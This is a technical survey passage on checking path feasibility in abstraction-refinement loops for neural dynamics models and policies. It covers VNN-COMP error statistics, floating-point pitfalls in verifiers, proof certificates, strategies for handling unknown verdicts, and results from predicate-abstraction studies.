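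The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). With no tolerance, the main track had about 13,100 correct answers and 62 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss by up to 0.000001, errors rose to 495. All 433 additional errors were proofs of safety that a near-miss counterexample contradicted, and 382 of them came from one tool, SobolBox.

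Some of those proofs may have been correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) points out that a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool can prove the original property while another finds a violation of the relaxed one. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. In a refinement loop, such a near miss should count as unknown, like an unconfirmed delta-sat answer.

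The 2026 main track had about 24,400 correct answers and 1,135 errors, which were either wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Agate, an early-stage tool, produced 955 of the errors. None of its counterexamples were accepted, so many of its errors were probably violations reported without valid evidence. The other twelve tools produced 180 errors in total. One of them, alpha-beta-CROWN, had a single error and 3,164 correct answers. These totals combine false proofs with missing counterexamples, so they aren't enough to determine how often a "spurious" verdict would be wrong.

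### When "spurious" is wrong

A false "spurious" verdict is harder to catch because it comes with no concrete execution to replay. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers currently give no evidence for such answers, even though the tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and users have reported several false proofs.

The harm from this mistake depends on what the loop does next. Suppose the check labels the path A, B, C spurious, although it is feasible with inputs up to 0.35. A loop that only splits cells might split B at 1.5 and recompute the transitions. The abstraction still contains the trajectory 1, 1.6, 2.1, now as a path through the upper piece of B, so the model checker can report it again. The mistake delays finding the bug, and if the check keeps repeating it, the loop may never finish, but it won't certify the model as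 safe.

If the loop instead deletes the transition from B to C, it removes the only way into C. The model checker then finds no path to an unsafe cell, and the loop reports a false safety proof. Blocking only the path A, B, C would do less damage here, because the model checker could still report A, B, B, C, which is also feasible. But if the loop uses a faulty check to rule out B, C in every path, the effect is the same as deleting the transition.

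Splitting a cell is safe only if the recomputed transitions are complete. Leaving out a transition from one cell to another assumes that f sends no state of the first cell into the second. If that assumption is false, the effect is the same as deleting a real transition.

One test that takes little compute is to simulate trajectories, record the cells they visit, and run the feasibility check on those paths. All of them are feasible, so any "spurious" verdict reveals an error. VNN-COMP has a similar test with known answers. It converts 100 random logic formulas, half of which have a solution, into ReLU networks, and the tools must determine which formulas have one.

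### Verifiers misled by rounding

Szász and colleagues showed that a verifier can be right about a network computed in real-number arithmetic and still miss dangerous behaviour in the deployed network. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a hidden unit that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The unit outputs 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and an output of 0 makes the network give wrong answers. The network's accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

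They tested ten verifier setups, including several built on beta-CROWN, on either this network or a version that misbehaves in 64-bit arithmetic instead. All ten missed the hidden behaviour. They also missed it in the hardest of three networks whose behaviour depends on the order of addition, but detected it in the easiest. A 2021 attack by Zombori and others exploited rounding inside the verifier's own optimiser. In the new tests, it still misled MIPVerify and two other tools that use optimisation, but not the tools that rely on bound propagation alone.

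These researchers built their networks to deceive. A dynamics model trained on ordinary data is unlikely to contain weights of 16 million that cancel each other, so the greater risk is ordinary rounding error that grows along a path.

The path query can include rounding error as a disturbance w(t). When a unit adds n terms in floating point, in any order, the error is at most about n times the format's relative rounding error times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 33 terms of magnitude at most 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, this bound is about 0.000065. The engineer carries these errors through the layers to bound the error for one copy of the network, then lets w(t) vary within that bound at every step. A "spurious" verdict then also covers the deployed network. Without inputs, the path A, B, C stays spurious for disturbances up to about 0.32, so rounding cannot change that verdict. For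 the digit network with the hidden unit, the error bound would be larger than 1, and the check would probably return "unknown" instead of a false proof.

Another option is to verify the network's program code directly, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without extra models of mathematical functions, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. These tools probably can't handle long unrolled networks.

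### Proof certificates

A solver can also export a proof of its "spurious" verdict for a small, separate program to check. The proof for each case is a short list of multipliers. Take the path A, B, C with inputs up to 0.2, which branch-and-bound refuted in two cases. If the unit in the second copy is off,

x(2) = 0.25x(0) + 0.5u(0) + u(1) + 1.125.

Multiplying x(0) ≤ 1 by 0.25, u(0) ≤ 0.2 by 0.5 and u(1) ≤ 0.2 by 1, then adding the results, gives x(2) ≤ 1.675. This contradicts x(2) ≥ 2. The multipliers form a Farkas certificate, which exists for every infeasible system of linear inequalities. If the unit is on, multipliers of 0.5 and 1 give x(1) ≤ 1.45, which contradicts x(1) ≥ 1.5.

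The checker confirms that the cases cover both states of each split unit, then does the multiplication and addition for each case. This requires no search, but the number of cases can be enormous. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking one certificate with exact fractions takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

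*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou and tested them on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. Marabou proved 113 queries infeasible, with about 1.46 million cases in total. The checker rejected the certificates for 77 of these cases, from 16 queries. A more precise SMT solver, cvc5, then proved all 77 infeasible in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's verdicts were correct despite the faulty proofs. A path check could also use a more precise solver when the checker rejects a certificate.

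Storing the proofs takes a lot of memory. In later tests on the same networks, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) discards intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need. The simplest version of the method eliminated the memory failures and increased the number of solved queries from 123 to 151. Across six sets of benchmarks, the full method made proofs 37 to 82% smaller. One set, cersyve, resembles the present problem because its networks, which have 65 to 198 ReLU units, combine a safety certificate with a control policy and the system's dynamics. On this set, the method increased average verification time from 87 to 93 seconds and reduced proof-checking time from 13.8 to 2.6 seconds.

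The checker can also have errors. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one that uses exact arithmetic, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024). Their 2025 version, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, comes with a formal proof that the checker is correct. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach in the proof assistant Lean, where a small checker tests bounds and certificates from untrusted solvers.

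A certificate proves only that the query given to the checker has no solution. If the query omits a rounding disturbance or uses a wrong bound on a ReLU unit, the proof can be valid even though the path is feasible. In the 2022 work, Marabou also simplified each query before it started recording the proof, so the certificate did not cover errors in that step.

A refinement loop can store the solver's certificates and check them only when it is about to report that the model is safe. At that point it needs valid proofs for the deletions that still apply and for every transition it left out of the final abstraction. Splits need no proof, and many early deletions no longer matter once later splits replace the cells involved.

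## What to do when the check returns unknown

Replays and certificates can confirm an answer, but many checks end without one, leaving the loop with neither a witness nor a proof that the path is spurious. The next step depends largely on why the check stopped.

| Cause | Try first | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Resume from the unresolved subproblems, or change solver | Starting the same search again |
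| Bounds too loose | Split a ReLU unit, an input or a state | Repeating the same propagation |
| Failed gradient search | Bound propagation | Restarting from nearby points |
| Delta-sat, or a solution that fails on replay | Gradient search from that solution, then a smaller tolerance | More time at the same tolerance |
| Unsupported operation | Rewrite the operation, or change tool | More time or smaller cells |

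A branch-and-bound solver that times out has usually refuted part of the query already. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the subproblems that the solver did not split further and starts later calls from them. This generally made verification much faster, but could slow it down when the saved list grew too long. The method should suit a refinement loop, because shrinking a cell only adds constraints, so any subproblem the solver has refuted stays refuted.

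Changing the solver can help more than extending the time limit. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the best method in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) settled 98.40% of the properties within one hour, while Reluplex settled 79.26% within two hours. Newer tools have since replaced both. One of them, alpha-beta-CROWN, runs on GPUs and won the 2025 neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP).

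If the path looks feasible, the order of the search matters too. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) proposes prioritizing the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It also describes a version that sometimes tries less promising subproblems, because a greedy order can get stuck among misleading ones. On a spurious path, the order matters less because the solver has to refute every subproblem.

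When the check returns unknown because the bounds are loose, the next step is splitting. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that bound propagation alone cannot settle every query, but combining it with splitting can. Comparing the bound with the best trajectory found so far helps judge whether a proof is close. For the path A, B, C with inputs up to 0.2, the relaxation allows x(2) to reach 2.125, while real trajectories reach at most 1.675. Since C starts at 2, proving the path infeasible requires lowering the bound by just over 0.125, while showing it feasible would require a trajectory that reaches 0.325 higher. The proof looks closer, and a single split completes it. This comparison is only a rule of thumb, because a search stuck in a local minimum can make a feasible path look far from feasible.

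An unsupported operation is a limitation of the verifier and is unrelated to the path. Sometimes the engineer can rewrite the operation exactly with ReLU units, for example |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) or max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Otherwise, another verifier may support it. In the 2025 competition described by Kaulen and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT entered all 25 benchmarks, nnenum entered 12 and CORA nine, though teams may skip a benchmark for reasons other than unsupported operations. Gradient search may still work, because it only needs to run and differentiate the network.

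### Comparing the responses

If these remedies fail, or would take too long, the loop has five options.

| Response | Is it sound? | Progress | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a costlier method on the same path | Yes | A complete solver eventually decides any ReLU path | Can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units |
| Check a shorter prefix or window | Yes | Settles the path only if the shorter piece is infeasible | Usually low |
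| Split cells as if the path were spurious | Yes, if the loop recomputes the transitions | Often makes later checks easier, but may never end | More cells and more transition checks |
| Set the path aside and examine another | Yes, if the loop remembers that the path is unresolved | May find a witness elsewhere | Low at first, but the list can grow |
| Stop and report "undecided" | Yes | Partial results only | None |

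Whether to use a slower method or split the cells depends mostly on how many units are unstable, meaning they could be either on or off within the cells. A dozen unstable units have at most 4,096 on/off patterns, so an exact solver will probably finish. With several hundred, ten times as much computing time covers only about three more units in the worst case, because three more units multiply the number of patterns by eight. Halving a cell may settle many units at once.

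When the check returns unknown, the loop can set the path aside by having the model checker skip that exact sequence of cells for now. This makes sense when the model checker can find other paths that are easier to check, since a witness on any path ends the loop. If no other unsafe path remains, the loop still can't report that the model is safe. It can report that any unsafe trajectory must follow one of the paths set aside, which may show an engineer where to look.

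Stopping can also produce a partial result. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* looks for the largest set of initial states that are guaranteed to satisfy the specification, rather than a single yes-or-no answer. A refinement loop can similarly list the initial cells from which the abstraction has no path to an unsafe cell. Those cells are proven safe even if others remain undecided.

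Guessing is seldom worth the risk. Under the 2025 competition's scoring, a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, so a guess gains points on average only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. For an engineer, the consequences of a false safety proof could be far worse.

### Why splitting is sound without a verdict

Peper and colleagues give two conditions for a sound abstraction. First, every state must lie in some cell, and every initial state must lie in an initial cell. Second, for each cell P, every state that f can reach from P in one step must lie in one of P's successors in the abstraction.

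Suppose the loop splits P into two pieces and recomputes the transitions into and out of them. The pieces together cover P, and the new abstraction includes every transition that some trajectory makes, so both conditions still hold. They hold whether or not the old path was feasible, so the loop can split P even when the check returns unknown.

When the loop recomputes transitions and labels, the abstraction must include a transition if the solver cannot decide whether a piece leads to another cell. A piece that might contain an initial or unsafe state must keep that label. An unknown result for a whole path changes nothing.

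Deleting a path, by contrast, assumes that no trajectory follows it. After an unknown verdict, deleting it could hide a real violation, just as a wrong "spurious" verdict can. Peper and colleagues list removing behaviour without a certificate among four typical mistakes in building abstractions. They recommend removing behaviour only after proving, with certainty or with a stated statistical confidence, that the system does not have it.

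Splitting takes some computation, but each transition check involves only one copy of the dynamics network. Suppose ten other cells lead to P, P leads to ten other cells, and P also leads to itself. After P splits in two, there are 44 possible transitions to check: 20 into the pieces, 20 out of them, and four within and between them. Vinzent and colleagues reduce this work by storing a witness for each transition, a concrete step from one cell to the other. When P splits, each stored witness still proves that one of the new transitions is possible. In the example, the 21 stored witnesses leave 23 transitions to check. Vinzent and colleagues also skip any transition that was already impossible between the larger cells.

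Refinement can also move cell boundaries without adding cells. *S^3* (Peper, Gast et al., 2026) keeps the number of intervals in each coordinate fixed and adjusts their widths by gradient descent to reduce the behaviour that the abstraction allows but the system lacks. It computes the transitions from guaranteed enclosures, so the abstraction is sound whatever the widths. These enclosures require twice-differentiable dynamics, which rules out ReLU networks, but CROWN bounds could probably be used instead.

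Deciding where to split is harder after an unknown verdict. The interpolants that Rümmer describes come from a proof that the path is infeasible, and an unknown verdict comes without one. One alternative is to run a single trajectory and split where it leaves the path.

### Replaying one path instead of solving the query

Vinzent and colleagues built their 2023 refinement loop around this idea. Their network is a policy, and the dynamics are known linear rules that give the effect of every action. The state variables are bounded integers. The abstraction groups states by which predicates (conditions such as "position is at least 6") they satisfy.

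An exact check of an n-step path would need n copies of the policy in one query. The loop avoids this by testing one concrete path:

1. An SMT solver looks for a concrete path from an initial state to an unsafe one that uses the required actions, ignoring what the policy would choose. If there is none, the abstract path is spurious, and the loop refines the abstraction using the known rules.
2. If the solver finds a concrete path, the tool runs the policy on each of its states in order.
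3. If the policy always chooses the required action, the violation is real and the loop ends.
4. If the policy chooses a different action in some state, the tool refines the abstraction at the first such state.

In the last case, the check does not determine whether the abstract path is feasible. The policy does not follow this concrete path, but it might follow another one that uses the same actions from a different starting state. The loop still refines the abstraction, as if the abstract path were spurious.

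There are two refinement rules. Suppose a delivery truck's state consists of its position and its load. The abstract path requires the action "cross", but at position 3 with load 4 the policy chooses "unload". When building the abstraction, the tool found a witness for this transition in the same abstract state, at position 6 with load 1, where the policy chooses "cross".

*Concretization exclusion* separates the state that failed from every other state. It adds the predicates position ≤ 2, position ≥ 4, load ≤ 3 and load ≥ 5, which are all false only in the state that failed, where position is 3 and load is 4.

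*Witness splitting* separates the failed state from the witness. It adds position < 6 and load > 1, which are true in the failed state and false in the witness. This cuts the two-variable space into at most four pieces, while concretization exclusion can cut it into nine. With ten variables, the limits are 1,024 and 59,049.

In both cases, the tool also adds the matching conditions at earlier steps, as it does for an infeasible prefix. For example, if the previous action moves the truck forward by one, "position < 6" after the action means "position < 5" before it.

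Both rules only approximate the policy's real decision boundary. *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, an earlier version of the work by Vinzent and Hoffmann, explains that an exact predicate would add an extra copy of the network to later transition queries, which would soon become too hard to solve. With simple predicates, each query involves only one decision of the policy. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), tools for checking single decisions are the most mature in the field, and most scalable methods build on them.

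### Results on neural policies

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and allowed each policy 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In the block-stacking problems, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the sliding-tile puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe, and in the transport problem, a truck has to cross a bridge with limited capacity. The table shows the results with witness splitting.

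| Problem | Policies | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Unresolved | Time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9–25,082 s |
| Six blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 255–5,934 s |
| Eight blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 169–29,156 s |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 281–42,286 s |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1–64 s |
| Total | 27 | 14 | 6 | 7 | |

Concretization exclusion solved 17 of the policies, three fewer than witness splitting, but it was faster on 11, mostly easier ones. Guiding the search for abstract paths had a larger effect. The tool first explores the abstract states whose predicates best match the unsafe condition. Without this guidance, witness splitting solved 13 policies, and the time for one unsafe eight-block policy rose from 169 to 28,757 seconds.

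The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none of the policies safe with any of its methods, but one method, a variant of bounded model checking, found an unsafe path for all six unsafe policies. On three of them, at least one nuXmv method was faster than the refinement loop. However, the unsafe paths were only one to four steps long, so nuXmv needed few copies of the network. Longer paths could have been much harder to find.

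Refining without a verdict can add many iterations. For one transport policy, the unsafe path had only one step, but the loop needed 22 iterations to confirm it. Twenty of those refined the abstraction because the policy had chosen a different action. Vinzent and colleagues suggest that the loop was repeatedly searching for the right starting state. An exact check of this path would have needed only one copy of the policy. Still, the loop finished in 64 seconds, while nuXmv's fastest method took 1,500 seconds.

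### Why the guarantee needs finitely many states

Vinzent and colleagues prove that their loop always ends, either with a real unsafe path or with an abstraction that proves the policy safe. Each refinement separates at least two concrete states that shared an abstract state, so a system with N states can be refined at most N − 1 times. After N − 1 refinements, every abstract state contains a single concrete state, and the abstraction has no spurious behaviour left.

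The proof does not require each refinement to remove the reported path, and a spurious path can survive several refinements. The proof also holds if the path is feasible, because splitting never removes the real violation. But the theorem gives no useful time limit, as the seven unresolved policies show.

A continuous state space has infinitely many states to separate, so the argument fails. A neural dynamics model also has no separate set of known rules to supply a concrete path. The loop could instead choose a starting state and inputs, run the network until the trajectory leaves the abstract path, and apply witness splitting there.

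In the three-cell model without inputs, a trajectory that starts at 0.8 moves to 1.15 in B and then to 1.325, but the path requires it to be in C by then. Suppose the witness for the transition from B to C is 1.9. Witness splitting cuts B at 1.9, but states in the lower piece, such as 1.8, still lead to C. The next cuts might be at 1.8, 1.75 and 1.725. The cuts can approach 1.7 forever without removing the lower piece's transition to C, so the same spurious path returns each time. If states had to be multiples of 0.01, at most 21 cuts would be needed, because only 21 such values lie between 1.70 and 1.90.

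Cutting halfway between 1.15 and 1.9, at 1.525, removes the path A, B, C. But the lower piece still contains states just above 1.5, which climb into the upper piece and then into C, so a longer spurious path remains. No rule based only on a failed state and a witness is sure to find the cut at 1.5 that completes the proof.

A deployed model has finitely many states because a computer stores numbers with finitely many digits, but in practice there are too many to check one by one. There are about 8.4 million 32-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2, so four state variables in that range have about 5 × 10^27 combinations.

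### Later work by the same group

In the 2023 workshop paper *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to choose better splits. Starting from the witness, they used a solver to find which variables could change without changing the policy's decision, and split only on the others. They also tried different cutting points between the witness and the failed state. Some versions were faster on some problems, but none was clearly best.

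*Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) showed that a "safe" result can depend on how the model treats unavailable actions. The original policies could choose an action that was unavailable in the current state, which ended the run. When Vinzent and Hoffmann restricted policies to the available actions, one sliding-tile policy that had been proved safe turned out to be unsafe, because it had avoided danger only by stalling. A similar error could occur with a dynamics model if the abstraction ended every trajectory that left the grid of cells and counted it as safe.

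The group's *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* also applies the approach to policies made of decision trees. Vinzent later co-wrote a 2025 paper on fuzzing, which tests a policy on many automatically generated cases.

In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues extended the refinement loop to actions with random outcomes. A counterexample is then a set of abstract paths whose total probability exceeds a chosen limit. The new tool uses an SMT solver to check whether the policy can follow individual paths, instead of only replaying one concrete path. On the transport problems, these checks took almost all the time spent analysing counterexamples. But that analysis took at most 21% of the total running time, so the checks were not the main reason those problems timed out.

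The tool finished analysing 16 of 32 policies. For one four-block policy, it showed that the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state is between 17% and 19%. The tool can fail to recognise a real counterexample because it tests only one of the possible sets of paths. When this happens, it refines the abstraction and continues. The proof that it eventually stops also relies on there being a finite number of states. Extending the method to continuous state variables remains future work.

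### A staged procedure

A practical loop can start with quick methods and use slower ones only when those fail. The limits below are suggestions for a ReLU dynamics model with up to about a hundred hidden units and paths of up to about 20 steps.

| Stage | Starting limit | Possible result | Basis for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search and replay | 10 s | Witness | Common practice in verifiers |
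| Bound propagation along the path | 10 s | Proof that the path is spurious | Common practice in verifiers |
| Branch-and-bound | 100 s | Either | Strong results on single networks |
| Exact solver | 300 s | Either | Good results on small networks |
| Split a cell and run the model checker again | None | A finer abstraction | Results on neural policies with finitely many states |

Good evidence supports the order of the first four stages. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier NNV first runs simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a coarse enclosure of the network's outputs, then a tighter one, and finally an exact calculation where possible. Alpha-beta-CROWN also starts with a quick search and bounds, and on smaller networks it can pass its tight bounds to an integer-programming solver. Most of this experience comes from single networks such as image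 classifiers, so the best order for long unrolled models could differ.

Splitting after an unknown verdict is always sound, but whether it works well on learned dynamics is a matter of judgement. The results on neural policies are encouraging, though those systems had known rules and integer states. It is reasonable to split the cell where the best trajectory leaves the path, along the coordinate that most affects the bound. If the cells leave hundreds of units unstable, the loop can skip the exact solver and split immediately.

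The time limits are also a judgement. A path that uses every stage takes seven minutes, so a 12-hour run could handle about 100 such paths, not counting the time for model checking. For comparison, the successful witness-splitting run with the most iterations took 72, at about nine minutes each, and Bogomolov and colleagues had to test 231 paths in one problem. If a loop produces many more paths, the limits should be shorter at first.

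The loop can keep unresolved queries on a list and double their time limit at each retry. Even if every retry starts from the beginning, the total time is less than four times what a single run would have needed. Suppose a query needs 500 seconds and the first limit is 100. The first three attempts fail after 100, 200 and 400 seconds, and the fourth finishes after 500, for a total of 1,200. Resuming from saved subproblems would reduce this total.

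Endpoint queries are also worth running in parallel, since the nuXmv results suggest that they are often good at finding violations. If the horizon and time limits keep growing, a complete solver will eventually find any violation in a ReLU model, apart from rounding errors. Splitting cells after failed replays does not guarantee this.

Finally, the loop needs a rule for when to stop splitting cells. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) splits a cell whenever the controller could take more than one action there, but stops at a minimum width. A path-based loop can use a similar limit. For a learned model, a sensible minimum is the model's typical prediction error, because narrower cells make distinctions finer than the model can reliably predict. If a proof needs narrower cells, improving the model or adding a safety margin would probably help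 more than splitting further.
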